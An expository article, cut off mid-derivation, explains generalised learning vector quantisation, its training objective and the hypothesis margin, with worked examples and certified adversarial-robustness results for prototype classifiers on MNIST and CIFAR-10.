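# Generalised learning vector quantisation and the hypothesis margin: how prototype classifiers get generalisation and robustness guarantees

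## Nearest-prototype classifiers and what a guarantee says

A nearest-prototype classifier gives each input the label of the closest point in a short list of labelled points, called prototypes. Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) is a family of rules for moving the prototypes to good positions during training. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the late 1980s, and in 1995 Sato and Yamada published generalised LVQ (GLVQ), which minimises a differentiable loss function instead of using Kohonen's rules. LVQ is old and its models are small by current standards, but it still attracts research because two distances that the classifier already computes are enough to prove that no small change to a given input can alter its label. Half the difference between those distances, called the hypothesis margin, also appears in bounds on the error for new data.

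### The nearest-prototype rule

An input x is a vector of n numbers; for a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel. The classifier consists of a finite set W of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, a fixed label c(w) for each prototype w, and a distance d. It classifies x in one step:

label(x) = c(w\*), where w\* is the prototype in W with the smallest d(x, w).

Take two prototypes in the plane, (0, 0) for class A and (4, 0) for class B, with straight-line distance. The input (1, 1) is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the first and √10 ≈ 3.16 from the second, so it gets label A. Every other point whose first coordinate is below 2 also gets label A.

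With more prototypes, the space divides into a Voronoi diagram, in which each prototype has a cell containing the points closer to it than to any other prototype. Under straight-line distance, the border between two neighbouring cells is flat and runs midway between their prototypes. Crossing a border between cells of the same class doesn't change the label, so the decision boundary consists only of the borders between cells of different classes. A designer can make this boundary follow a curve as closely as needed by adding prototypes.

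Nearest-neighbour classification applies the same rule, using every training example as a fixed prototype. Memory and running time then grow with the data, and a single mislabelled example gives its wrong label to every point nearest to it. In 2002, Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, presented a small set of prototypes as a remedy for both problems, since it makes the computation feasible and may fit less of the noise.

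The saving shows on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier that keeps all the training images gets 96.9% of the test images right. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reached 97.3% with 4,000 learned prototypes. The other dataset used in most of the measurements is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. It is much harder for these methods because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of thing. A GLVQ model with 128 prototypes per class gets only 48.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images right.

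### Kohonen's learning rule

LVQ training goes through the labelled examples one at a time. In the basic version, LVQ1, the program finds the prototype w nearest to the current example x. If the two have the same label, it pulls the prototype towards the example:

w ← w + α(x − w).

If the labels differ, it pushes the prototype away:

w ← w − α(x − w).

All other prototypes stay where they are. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. *LVQ_PAK* (Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues, 1992), a software manual, recommends starting below 0.1 and lowering α over time. With α = 0.1 and an example at (1, 1), a prototype at (0, 0) moves to (0.1, 0.1) if its label is right and to (−0.1, −0.1) if it is wrong.

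A later variant, LVQ2.1, updates the two prototypes nearest to an example together. It does so only when exactly one of them has the right label and the example lies close to the midplane between them. The update moves the correctly labelled prototype towards the example and the other away from it, which shifts that part of the border. The manual advised a small learning rate and few steps for this variant, because the rule does not keep the prototypes in sensible places over a long run.

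These rules were heuristics. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) notes that the original algorithm has no cost function that would ensure convergence, and that the early rules were sensitive to the prototypes' starting positions. The manual also reports that accuracy on test data rose to a peak and then slowly declined as training continued. It suggests stopping after perhaps 50 to 200 steps per prototype, but says that only experience can determine the number. Users had to test a trained set of prototypes to find out how well it would do on new data.

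### Norms, seminorms and the Lipschitz constant

A norm assigns a length to a vector, and the distance between two points is the length of their difference. Three norms recur in this field. For the vector (3, −4):

- the ℓ1 norm adds the absolute values of the entries: 3 + 4 = 7;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is the ordinary length: √(9 + 16) = 5;
- the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value: 4.

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers often allow changes of ℓ∞ size 0.3, so every pixel may shift by up to 0.3 at once. If all 784 pixels shift by 0.3, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A common ℓ2 limit on the same images is 1.58, which is enough to shift every pixel by about 0.056, or to turn two black pixels fully white (length √2 ≈ 1.41) but not three (√3 ≈ 1.73).

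A norm gives each vector a length that is never negative. Multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the absolute value of that number, lengths satisfy the triangle inequality ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, and only the zero vector has length zero. A seminorm need not meet the last condition. For example, the seminorm ‖(a, b)‖ = |a| puts (2, 0) and (2, 9) at distance zero, so a nearest-prototype classifier that uses it must give both points the same label. Seminorms matter here because some members of the LVQ family learn their distance from the data, and training may discard a direction altogether.

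Squared Euclidean distance, which many LVQ programs use to avoid computing a square root, does not come from a seminorm. It violates the triangle inequality: on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Squaring doesn't change which prototype is nearest, so the labels stay the same, but a proof that relies on the triangle inequality must use the unsquared distances.

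The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs, or formally, the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for all x and y. For example, f(x) = 3x has constant 3. As a function of x, the distance from x to a fixed prototype has a constant of at most 1, because by the triangle inequality, moving x by r changes that distance by at most r. Neural networks have no such limit unless their designers impose one.

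### Attacks, certificates and exact verification

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, small in some chosen norm, for which the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ wrongly. In the two-prototype example, the border is at Euclidean distance 1 from the input (1, 1), directly to the right. For image-recognition networks, the change needed is often too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation of size up to ε. It is hard to obtain because it depends on every such perturbation.

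One way to test a classifier's robustness is to run an attack, a procedure that searches for an adversarial perturbation. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the input in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and brings the input back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. If an attack succeeds, the classifier is not robust at that input. But a better search might succeed where an attack fails, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) report in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on 49 published defences, the accuracy was lower than originally claimed in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight cases.

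One can also try to prove that no counterexample exists. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label of a given input, and the size it establishes is the certified radius. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifier sound if it never approves an input that a permitted perturbation could flip. A sound certifier may still turn down inputs that are in fact safe, because its method of proof is too coarse. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are correct and have a certified radius of at least ε, is therefore a lower limit. (Some certificates for neural networks rest on random sampling and hold only with high probability; those for nearest-prototype classifiers involve no chance.)

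Exact verification gives a definite answer for every input. The problem is NP-complete for deep neural networks, so in practice exact methods are limited to small networks. For nearest-prototype classifiers with Euclidean distance, exact verification is feasible on a full test set.

A GLVQ model trained on MNIST with the ℓ∞ norm shows how stronger attacks and sharper proofs narrow the range that contains the exact robust accuracy. In 2020, *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, by Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, reported a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of 96.34%. With perturbations of up to 0.3 allowed, the model's accuracy under projected gradient descent was 83.61% and its certified robust accuracy was 79.42%. The exact robust accuracy had to lie between the last two figures, which left the robustness of 419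 of the 10,000 test images undetermined. Without changing the model, Voráček and Hein later used AutoAttack to lower the upper limit to 81.04% and a sharper proof to raise the lower limit to 80.76%, leaving 28 images undetermined.

The ordering can also be used to check the proofs, since an attack that pushed accuracy below the certified figure would expose a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports such a test for a neural network, and accuracy under attack did not fall below the certified figure at any perturbation size tested.

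Exact values allow a fair comparison between learned prototypes and stored data. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein found that a GLVQ model had a robust accuracy of 67.1% for perturbations of ℓ2 size 1.58, compared with 47.3% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The GLVQ model was slightly less accurate on clean images (95.8% against 96.9%).

### A bound on average error and a radius for one input

The literature on LVQ contains guarantees of two kinds, and the word "margin" occurs in both, which makes them easy to confuse.

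A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the probability that a classifier mislabels a new input, assuming that training examples and new inputs are drawn independently from the same source. It limits the average error and does not show which new inputs the classifier will mislabel. The limit depends on quantities known after training, such as the number of examples, the number of prototypes and the share of training examples with a small margin. It holds with a stated probability, say 95%, because the training data may happen to be unrepresentative. Crammer and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for nearest-prototype classifiers.

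A certified radius applies to one input. If the radius at x is r, the classifier gives every point within distance r of x the same label as x, whatever the source of the data and however the perturbation arose. Mangal and colleagues stress that this guarantee is local. To certify an input elsewhere in the space, one has to compute a new radius. The radius also doesn't show that the label is correct, which requires knowing the true class.

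A classifier can have low average error without having a useful radius. Suppose that all inputs of class A sit at 0.499 on a line and all inputs of class B at 0.501, with the border at 0.5. The classifier never errs on data from this source, yet a shift of just over 0.001 can change the predicted class of any input. Something close to this happens in practice. Saralajew and colleagues also trained robust soft LVQ, a probabilistic relative of GLVQ with a different cost, and it classified 98.3% of clean MNIST images correctly, more than their GLVQ model. Under attack at ℓ∞ size 0.3, its accuracy was zero. A generalisation bound does not cover the perturbed images, because they are not drawn from the source that the bound assumes, which may almost never produce such images.

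A large radius does not imply accuracy either. A classifier that returns the same label for every input has an unlimited radius everywhere, since no perturbation can change its output, but on ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times in ten. Khan and colleagues make the same point about Lipschitz constants, noting that a constant function has the best possible value, 0, but is useless for prediction.

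Certified robust accuracy uses both ideas. Each radius is proven, but the percentage is an average over a sample of test inputs, so it has ordinary sampling error as an estimate for new inputs under attack. For a share near 81% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. The two limits for the GLVQ model on MNIST are only 0.28 points apart, so resolving the 28 images that account for the gap would hardly improve the estimate.

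## The GLVQ training objective

GLVQ was designed to fix a problem in LVQ2.1, the variant of Kohonen's rules that moves two prototypes at a time. In *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995), Sato and Yamada observed that LVQ2.1's prototypes drift further and further apart during long training, which worsens recognition. They replaced the rule with gradient descent on a cost function whose updates don't cause this drift.

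### Why prototypes diverge under LVQ2.1

Let w⁺ be the nearest prototype with the same label as the example x, and w⁻ the nearest with a different label, at distances d⁺ and d⁻ from x. LVQ2.1 pulls w⁺ towards x by adding α(x − w⁺) to it, and pushes w⁻ away by subtracting α(x − w⁻) from it. The pull therefore has length αd⁺ and the push has length αd⁻. When x is classified correctly, d⁻ is larger than d⁺ and the push is longer than the pull, so repulsion dominates once training has made most classifications correct.

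In a simple case, two equally common classes A and B have means a and b and one prototype each. Examples of class A move the prototype w_A by α(a − w_A) on average, and examples of class B move it by −α(b − w_A). The sum is α(a − b), which doesn't depend on w_A, so the prototype drifts at a constant rate. The prototype of class B drifts at the same rate in the opposite direction.

LVQ2.1 restricts its updates to examples in a window around the midplane, where the smaller of the ratios d⁺/d⁻ and d⁻/d⁺ exceeds a threshold s, usually between 0.5 and 0.7. This slows the drift at first. But when both prototypes are far away on opposite sides of the data, the two distances are always nearly equal, so every example falls inside the window.

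Biehl, Ghosh and Hammer (2007), in *Dynamics and Generalization Ability of LVQ Algorithms*, confirmed the divergence by analysing a model problem exactly. They trained two prototypes on two overlapping Gaussian clusters in a very high-dimensional space, where a few differential equations describe the whole course of learning. LVQ2.1 without a window diverged, while the older LVQ1 came close to the lowest achievable error.

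To find out what would prevent the drift, Sato and Yamada considered a family of rules with an exponent k:

w⁺ ← w⁺ + α(d⁻)ᵏ(x − w⁺)

w⁻ ← w⁻ − α(d⁺)ᵏ(x − w⁻)

The length of the pull divided by the length of the push is (d⁻/d⁺)ᵏ⁻¹. For a correctly classified example, d⁻/d⁺ is above 1, so the pull is longer exactly when k > 1, which is their convergence condition. LVQ2.1 violates it because it has k = 0. GLVQ satisfies it with k = 2, as the next subsection shows.

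They tested the condition on two classes of points in the plane, with one prototype per class and five values of k from 0 to 2. The distance between the prototypes grew steadily for k = 0, 0.5 and 1, and stayed constant for k = 1.5 and 2.

The condition does not prove convergence, because it compares only the lengths of the two steps, not their directions, and assumes the prototypes start in positions good enough that most examples are already classified correctly. Sato and Yamada discussed stability further in 1998, but Biehl and colleagues point out that this discussion omits the borders between cells, where the nearest prototype changes. Hammer and Villmann examined those borders in 2002.

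### The cost and its gradient

The cost rests on the relative distance difference. With squared Euclidean distances, which Sato and Yamada used, it is

μ(x) = ((d⁺)² − (d⁻)²) / ((d⁺)² + (d⁻)²).

It lies between −1 and +1 and is negative when x is classified correctly. A value near −1 means that x almost coincides with a prototype of its own class, compared with its distance from any other class, and a value of 0 puts x on the border. GLVQ minimises the sum over all training examples

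S = Σ f(μ(x)),

where f is an increasing function, for instance the identity f(μ) = μ or an S-shaped curve.

The denominator prevents the drift. If the cost were only the sum of the differences (d⁺)² − (d⁻)², then in the two-class case above, with n examples per class, the squared terms would cancel and the sum would equal 2n(a − b)·(w_B − w_A). This has no minimum, because moving the prototypes further apart along the line from a to b always lowers it. With the denominator, each μ is at least −1, and two prototypes far away on opposite sides give a μ near 0 for every example, which is worse than a well-placed pair achieves.

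Sato and Yamada recovered LVQ2.1 from the same framework by using the unnormalised difference and making f constant outside a window. They recovered LVQ1 by setting μ to (d⁺)² for correct examples and −(d⁻)² for incorrect ones. The LVQ1 loss is odd to minimise because it drops from positive to negative when an example becomes misclassified. This is consistent with Biehl and colleagues' remark that LVQ1 can't be straightforwardly interpreted as gradient descent.

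To train the prototypes, one differentiates f(μ) for a single example with respect to w⁺ and w⁻ and takes a small step downhill. The chain rule splits the derivative into three parts. The first is f′(μ), the slope of f. The second comes from the quotient rule. Differentiating μ with respect to (d⁺)² gives

2(d⁻)² / ((d⁺)² + (d⁻)²)²,

and differentiating it with respect to (d⁻)² gives

−2(d⁺)² / ((d⁺)² + (d⁻)²)².

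The third part is the derivative of the squared distance itself, which is −2(x − w⁺) for the right prototype and −2(x − w⁻) for the wrong one. Multiplying the parts and stepping against the gradient with learning rate α gives the two updates:

w⁺ ← w⁺ + α f′(μ) · 4(d⁻)² / ((d⁺)² + (d⁻)²)² · (x − w⁺)

w⁻ ← w⁻ − α f′(μ) · 4(d⁺)² / ((d⁺)² + (d⁻)²)² · (x − w⁻)

All other prototypes stay where they are. Some papers, including Sato and Yamada's, absorb the factor 4 into α, which matters only when comparing learning rates.

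The vectors x − w⁺ and x − w⁻ set the direction, which is the same as in Kohonen's rules.

The fractions set the strength of the pull and the push. The distance to the wrong prototype scales the pull on the right one, and the distance to the right prototype scales the push on the wrong one. This is the rule with k = 2, and the pull is d⁻/d⁺ times as long as the push. For a misclassified example this ratio is below 1, so GLVQ mainly pushes the wrong prototype away. Unsquared distances in μ give the same ratio, so the convergence condition doesn't depend on the squaring. The derivation works not only for Euclidean distance but for any distance that is differentiable in the prototype, including one that the program learns along with the prototypes.

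The common denominator makes the step size depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 leaves μ unchanged but makes each step 10 times shorter, although the prototypes now have 10 times as far to go, so the learning rate has to rise by a factor of 100. Sato and Yamada mention that dividing by (d⁺)² + (d⁻)² once instead of twice does not affect the convergence condition, and this version removes the dependence on scale.

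The slope f′(μ) is the same for both prototypes. It determines how much the example counts compared with other examples.

### One step worked through

Take w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (4, 0) and the example x = (1, 3), with f the identity and α = 1. The squared distances are 1 + 9 = 10 and 9 + 9 = 18, so μ = (10 − 18)/28 ≈ −0.286 and the example is correctly classified. Since f′ = 1, the coefficients are

- for w⁺: 4 × 18 / 28² ≈ 0.092;
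- for w⁻: 4 × 10 / 28² ≈ 0.051.

The right prototype moves by 0.092 × (1, 3), to about (0.09, 0.28). The wrong one moves by −0.051 × (−3, 3), to about (4.15, −0.15). The pull has length 0.29 and the push 0.22, and their ratio matches the formula's √(18/10) ≈ 1.34. The step lowers μ to about −0.414.

A single step on one example can change the distance between the prototypes, and here it grows from 4 to 4.08. An LVQ2.1 step with the same pull on w⁺ would push w⁻ nearly twice as far and leave the prototypes 4.22 apart.

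### The function f and border sensitivity

With the identity, every example has the same weight f′ = 1, however safely it is classified. The usual alternative is the sigmoid

f(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βμ)),

which rises from near 0 to near 1 around μ = 0, more abruptly for larger β. Its slope, βf(1 − f), peaks at μ = 0, so the examples near the class border get the most weight. How much more depends on β. The example above, at μ = −0.286, has 98% of the weight of an example on the border if β = 1, about 21% if β = 10 and about 1% if β = 20.

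As β grows, the sigmoid approaches a step from 0 to 1, and the cost approaches the number of misclassified training examples. With the identity, the cost does not approximate the error count, because moving a safe example from −0.5 to −0.6 lowers it as much as moving a misclassified one from 0.05 to −0.05. But a true step function would be useless for training, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the step. Sato and Yamada therefore let β grow during training, so that all examples contribute at first and the updates gradually narrow to those near the border.

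They showed the effect on points in the plane with a curved class boundary, using two prototypes per class. With the sigmoid, the number of errors fell to the minimum that the class overlap allows, but with the identity it levelled off above that minimum. LVQ2.1 improved at first and then slowly got worse, as the divergence would suggest.

The most systematic comparison is by Villmann, Ravichandran and colleagues (2019), in *Activation Functions for Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*. They took candidates for f from neural networks, including ReLU (max(0, μ)), swish (μ times the sigmoid) and softplus (log(1 + e^(βμ))). The four datasets were infrared spectra of meat, an aerial survey of farmland and forest in many wavelengths, and two tabular medical datasets, on breast cancer and diabetes. They gave each model one prototype per class and repeated every configuration 100 times. The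 table gives averages over the datasets, relative to ReLU.

| f | Accuracy relative to ReLU | Training epochs relative to ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid, β = 1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, best β | 1.06 | 3.29 |
| Swish, best β | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| Softplus, best β | 1.08 | 4.60 |

Villmann and colleagues recommend swish over the two standard choices, the identity and the sigmoid with β = 1. Swish matches the tuned sigmoid in about a sixth of the epochs. The two standard choices do almost equally badly because μ always lies between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid with β = 1 is close to a straight line. Even at the ends of that range, its slope is 79% of the peak. So the steepness seems to matter more than the family of curves.

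The order of the three best functions is less certain. Their accuracy ratios vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is more than the gaps between them. The experimenters also picked β by the same averaged accuracy that they report, which favours functions with a β to tune. The GLVQ cost requires an increasing function, and swish is not one. Its slope is slightly negative where βμ is below about −1.28, so the update pushes the right prototype a little away from examples that are already safely classified.

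The sigmoid remains in use. *Skeletal Prototypes on Iterative Nerve Expansions* (2026) replaces each class's separate prototypes with a skeleton of connected points and measures d⁺ and d⁻ to the nearest place on a skeleton. It still trains the points' positions on the same μ, using a sigmoid with an adjustable slope.

Researchers call GLVQ with a steep sigmoid border-sensitive. The sigmoid acts as a soft version of Kohonen's window. With a threshold of s = 0.65, the window admits examples with |μ| below about 0.41, whereas a steep sigmoid gradually reduces an example's influence on training as |μ| grows.

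Border-sensitive prototypes can lie far from the border. *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?* (Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden, 2017) distinguishes border sensitivity from the position of the prototypes. The examples that drive the updates lie along the border, but a pair of prototypes produces the same border whether both are close to it or both are equally far back. The cost can include a penalty on the distance between w⁺ and w⁻ to bring prototypes to the border, or a penalty on each example's distance to its nearest prototype to keep them in the middle of their classes.

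The same observation limits a common argument for LVQ, that a person can inspect a prototype as a typical member of its class. Prototypes often end up inside their classes, but Villmann and colleagues note in the same review that the GLVQ cost function does not ensure this.

An approximate error count is also a poor target when one class is much larger than the other, because a model can score well by neglecting the small class. Kaden, Hermann and Villmann (2014), in *Optimization of General Statistical Accuracy Measures for Classification*, used the same μ and sigmoid to build smooth versions of the counts of true and false positives and negatives. They then trained directly on the F-measure computed from these counts, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases found).

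The test used brain scans of 65 people, 34 of whom had the neurological form of Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. Ordinary GLVQ correctly classified 91% of these patients but only 72% of the other group. Training on the F-measure with equal weight on precision and recall raised these to 94% and 89%. Only the larger gain means much, because the gain among patients amounts to about one person.

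### Number and starting positions of prototypes

The user fixes the number of prototypes per class before training. More prototypes let the class border bend more but require more computation. Knowing the model size in advance helps on devices with little memory. Nova and Estévez used one prototype per class for a dataset of image regions, three for handwritten digits and fifteen for an artificial dataset in which each class forms several separate clusters.

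Starting positions matter because GLVQ moves only two prototypes per example, the nearest one of the example's class and the nearest one of any other class. A prototype that is never either of these is a dead unit, which takes up memory but receives no updates. Prototypes usually start at the mean of their class. When a class has several prototypes, they need small random offsets, because prototypes that start at the same point are equally far from every example.

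Some variants depend less on where the prototypes start because they move more prototypes at once. Supervised neural gas pulls every prototype of the right class towards the example, with a strength that depends on the prototype's rank by distance. H2M-LVQ replaces the distance to the nearest prototype with a harmonic average of the distances to all prototypes of the class, then gradually shifts to the nearest prototype's distance during training.

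Nova and Estévez tested these methods on the clustered artificial data from a deliberately bad start, with all prototypes placed around the mean of the whole dataset. The error was 6.7% for GLVQ, 6.8% for supervised neural gas and 2.9% for H2M-LVQ, though the difference between GLVQ and H2M-LVQ was not statistically significant. On the full set of 9,298 digit images, where the prototypes started at the class means, the error was 8.3% for GLVQ and 4.1% for supervised neural gas. LVQ2.1 did much worse, with errors between 24% and 33% on all the datasets.

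### The 1995 experiment on Chinese characters

Sato and Yamada worked at NEC, a Japanese electronics company, and wanted a classifier for printed Chinese characters. Neural networks already did well on digits and letters, but they needed a lot of computation for large character sets. Sato and Yamada used 13,000 samples of 500 characters in 13 fonts, half for training and half for testing. They represented each sample as 256 numbers recording the orientation of its strokes. Every method they tested had one prototype per character, which started at the mean of that character's training samples.

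| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Template matching (the class means, untrained) | 0.23% |
| LVQ2 | 0.18% |
| LVQ2.1 | 0.11% |
| Improved vector quantisation (their own earlier rule) | 0.08% |
| GLVQ | 0.05% |

On 6,500 test samples, these percentages correspond to 15, 12, 7, 5 and 3 errors. The gain over the untrained means is probably real, but the difference between 3 and 7 errors could easily be chance. The toy experiments on divergence are better evidence for the new objective than this table.

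The paper also used μ to detect doubtful cases. For an input with no known label, the predicted class stands in for the correct one, so μ is never positive. A value close to 0 means that a second class is almost as near as the predicted one. Rejecting inputs with μ of −0.02 or above would have removed 0.08% of the test samples, about five, and left no errors among the rest.

### Robust soft LVQ

Seo and Obermayer (2003), in *Soft Learning Vector Quantization*, started from probability instead of geometry. Their method, robust soft LVQ, treats each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian cloud of data with width σ. If all clouds are equally likely, the probability that x came from the cloud around prototype w_j is

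P(j | x) = exp(−‖x − w_j‖² / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − w_i‖² / 2σ²).

This is a softmax, the function that neural networks use to turn scores into probabilities, with the negative squared distances as scores. The probability of a class is the sum of the values for all its prototypes. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log P(right class | x) over the examples.

In the worked example with σ = 2, the difference of the squared distances and 2σ² are both 8, so the right class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With σ = 1, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02, although the input and prototypes have not moved. GLVQ has no equivalent effect, because μ depends only on the ratio of the distances. Squared distances of 1,000 and 1,800 give the same μ as 10 and 18, whereas robust soft LVQ with the same σ would give the right class a probability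 of almost 1.

The width is therefore an extra setting that users normally fix before training. In *Hyperparameter Learning in Robust Soft LVQ*, Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009) proposed adapting it by gradient steps along with the prototypes.

The updates also differ from those of GLVQ. Every prototype moves at every step, in proportion to its probability. With two classes and one prototype per class, both prototypes have the same coefficient, αP(wrong class | x)/σ². The pull and push then have the same proportions as in LVQ2.1, and the push is longer than the pull for every correctly classified example, contrary to Sato and Yamada's condition. The coefficient shrinks quickly as an example becomes safely classified, which restrains the prototypes' drift. When the classes overlap, examples on the wrong side also counteract the drift, but if the classes are perfectly separable, the loss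 keeps falling as the prototypes move apart.

For a very small σ, only misclassified examples move the prototypes. Biehl and colleagues analysed this limiting case exactly and were surprised to find that it generalised rather poorly. It improved when they restricted updates to examples in a window near the decision boundary.

No method is consistently best in experiments. Seo and Obermayer reported that robust soft LVQ classified better than LVQ2.1 on their benchmarks. In Nova and Estévez's tests, it had a lower error than GLVQ on the full set of digit images (5.7% against 8.3%) but a higher error on the image regions (21.2% against 12.1%) and the clustered artificial data (15.8% against 6.7%). They attribute its success on the digits to its prototypes not having to lie at the centres of their clusters, which helps when classes overlap.

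Nova and Estévez also list as an open problem that the GLVQ cost is not derived from a probabilistic model, as the cost of robust soft LVQ is. "Robust" in that name is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Of the two costs, only GLVQ's is directly linked to the hypothesis margin, through the difference of distances in the numerator of μ.

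## The hypothesis margin and the sample margin

In 2002, Crammer and colleagues showed what the hypothesis margin means geometrically. For a correctly classified input, it is the distance that every prototype can move before the input's label can change. ("Hypothesis" is the word in learning theory for a trained classifier.)

### Moving the input or moving the prototypes

A margin measures how much change a classification can withstand. Crammer and colleagues compared two definitions:

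- The sample margin is how far the input can move, in any direction, before its label changes. This is its distance to the decision boundary. Support vector machines, which in their basic form place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, rely on this margin.
- The hypothesis margin keeps the input fixed and moves the classifier. It is the largest r for which the label stays the same whenever each prototype moves by less than r. AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers by a weighted vote, uses a margin of this type.

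The second definition needs a measure of the distance between two sets of prototypes. Crammer and colleagues used the largest distance that any prototype has moved, so all prototypes may move at once, each in its own direction. Under either definition, the margin of a set of inputs is the smallest margin of any input in the set.

They considered the sample margin the more natural choice, but rejected it as hard to compute and numerically unstable. It is hard to compute because the boundary is made of pieces of many midplanes. The closest point on a midplane may lie in the cell of a third prototype, where the midplane isn't part of the boundary. Researchers have since found polynomial-time methods for Euclidean distance, but Voráček and Hein proved that the problem is NP-hard when the classifier uses ℓ∞ distance.

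In a small example of the instability, class A has a prototype at (−0.1, 0), class B has one at (0.1, 0), and the input is at (−1, 10). The border is the vertical line through the origin, so the sample margin is 1. Moving B's prototype up by 0.02 tilts the border only slightly, but the input is so far from both prototypes that the border now passes within 0.001 of it.

The hypothesis margin can't jump like this, because a margin of h stays at least h − r if no prototype moves further than r. In the example, it starts at only 0.01, a hundredth of the sample margin.

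### Deriving the formula

Let x be correctly classified, so d⁺ < d⁻, and let every prototype move by less than r. By the triangle inequality, w⁺ ends up less than d⁺ + r from x. Every prototype of another class started at distance d⁻ or more, so it ends up more than d⁻ − r away. If d⁺ + r ≤ d⁻ − r, some prototype of the right class is still the nearest and the label stays the same. Rearranging gives r ≤ (d⁻ − d⁺)/2, so the hypothesis margin is at least (d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

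To show that it is no larger, Crammer and colleagues constructed the worst movement. Every prototype of x's own class moves straight away from x, and every other prototype moves straight towards it, each by slightly more than (d⁻ − d⁺)/2. The nearest prototype of the right class is then further away than w⁻, and the label changes. All prototypes of the right class have to retreat, not only w⁺, because otherwise another one might take its place as the nearest. (A prototype that coincides with x can retreat in any direction.) The two halves of the argument together give

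hypothesis margin = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

In the worked example from the previous section, with w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (4, 0) and x = (1, 3), the distances are √10 ≈ 3.16 and √18 ≈ 4.24, so the margin is about 0.54. In the worst case, w⁺ moves to about (−0.17, −0.51) and w⁻ moves to about (3.62, 0.38). Both are then 3.70 from x, which puts x exactly on the border.

The formula needs unsquared distances. Squared distances would give (18 − 10)/2 = 4 in the example, but moving w⁻ by 4 would bring it almost to x. Notation also varies. For example, Nova and Estévez call d⁺ − d⁻ the hypothesis margin, which reverses the sign and doubles the size.

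Saralajew and colleagues extended the proof from Euclidean distance to any seminorm. The first half of the proof uses only the triangle inequality. The second half also uses the rule that multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the number's absolute value, so that a step of length r along the line through x changes the distance by exactly r.

For a misclassified input, (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 is negative, and its absolute value is how far the prototypes must move before the input can get its correct label. With three or more classes, a smaller movement may change the label to a different wrong one.

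### Why the hypothesis margin is never the larger

The hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin, because moving the input by a vector has the same effect on all the distances as moving every prototype by the opposite vector. Suppose the classifier gives x and x̄ different labels, and x̄ is at distance r from x. Shift all prototypes by x − x̄, which has length r. Each shifted prototype is now as far from x as the original was from x̄, so x gets the label that x̄ had. Moving the prototypes by r has changed the label of x, so the hypothesis margin is at most r. This holds for every such x̄, including those just across the decision border, so the hypothesis margin is at most the sample margin.

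The gap arises because the hypothesis margin must allow for prototypes moving separately as well as all together. In the worst movement, w⁺ and w⁻ usually go in different directions, and no displacement of the input is equivalent to that.

For two prototypes and Euclidean distance, the gap has a simple form:

sample margin / hypothesis margin = (d⁺ + d⁻) / ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖.

By the triangle inequality, this ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when x lies on the line segment between the prototypes. In the worked example it is 7.40/4 = 1.85, so the margins are 0.54 and 1. In the unstable example it is about 100, because the input is 10 units from two prototypes that are 0.2 apart. Saralajew and colleagues showed that, with any number of prototypes, the two margins are equal when the input coincides with a prototype.

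The triangle inequality also implies that d⁻ is at most d⁺ + ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖, so the hypothesis margin is at most half the distance between w⁺ and w⁻. The sample margin has no such limit, because an input can lie arbitrarily far from w⁺ on the side away from the border.

Papers sometimes confuse the two margins. Khan and colleagues, for example, describe the hypothesis margin as the distance to the decision boundary, but in general it is only a lower bound on that distance.

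### LVQ rules as gradient descent on a margin loss

Crammer and colleagues wanted training to produce large margins because larger margins lower their bound on the error for new data. They wrote θ for the margin (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 of one training example, chose a loss L(θ), and minimised the sum of L over the examples. They required L to be non-negative, and at least 1 for negative θ, so the sum is at least the number of training errors.

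Only w⁺ and w⁻ affect θ, so a descent step moves only these two prototypes. Differentiating the distances gives

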